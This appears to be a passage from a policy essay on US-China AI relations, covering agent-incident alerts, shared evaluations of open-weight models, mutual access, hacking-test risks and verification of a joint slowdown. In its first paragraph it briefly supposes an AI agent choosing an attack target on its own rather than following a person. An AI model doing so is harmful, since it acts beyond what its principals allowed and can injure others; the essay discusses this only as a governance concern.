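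An agreed way to describe what the agent did would help the government receiving the alert. That government would need to know, for example, whether the agent chose the target itself or followed a person's instructions. Otherwise, it might mistake an accident for an attack.

Common tests could also make either side less likely to panic over a capability gap that doesn't exist. If American and Chinese testers ran the same tasks on the same open-weight model and got the same score, they would have less to argue about when a new model came out. They could start with harmless tasks that are already public, so that neither side gave away secrets.

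Testing each other's best models would be much harder to arrange. American testers can already download many of China's leading models, so China would learn more from an exchange of access, and Washington would have little reason to agree. Hacking tests pose another problem because a good set of tasks can help an attacker.

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have argued that AI safety talks serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way. Both governments therefore have a reason to attend the talks, but also to say as little as possible.

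Shared measurement could eventually loosen Amodei's limit, which applies when China's projects are "unpaced". If both countries slowed down together, American companies could slow by more than their current lead without falling behind. A joint slowdown would require the kind of verification the House committee wants to fund. Test scores alone wouldn't be enough, because a country could submit a weaker model and withhold its best one.
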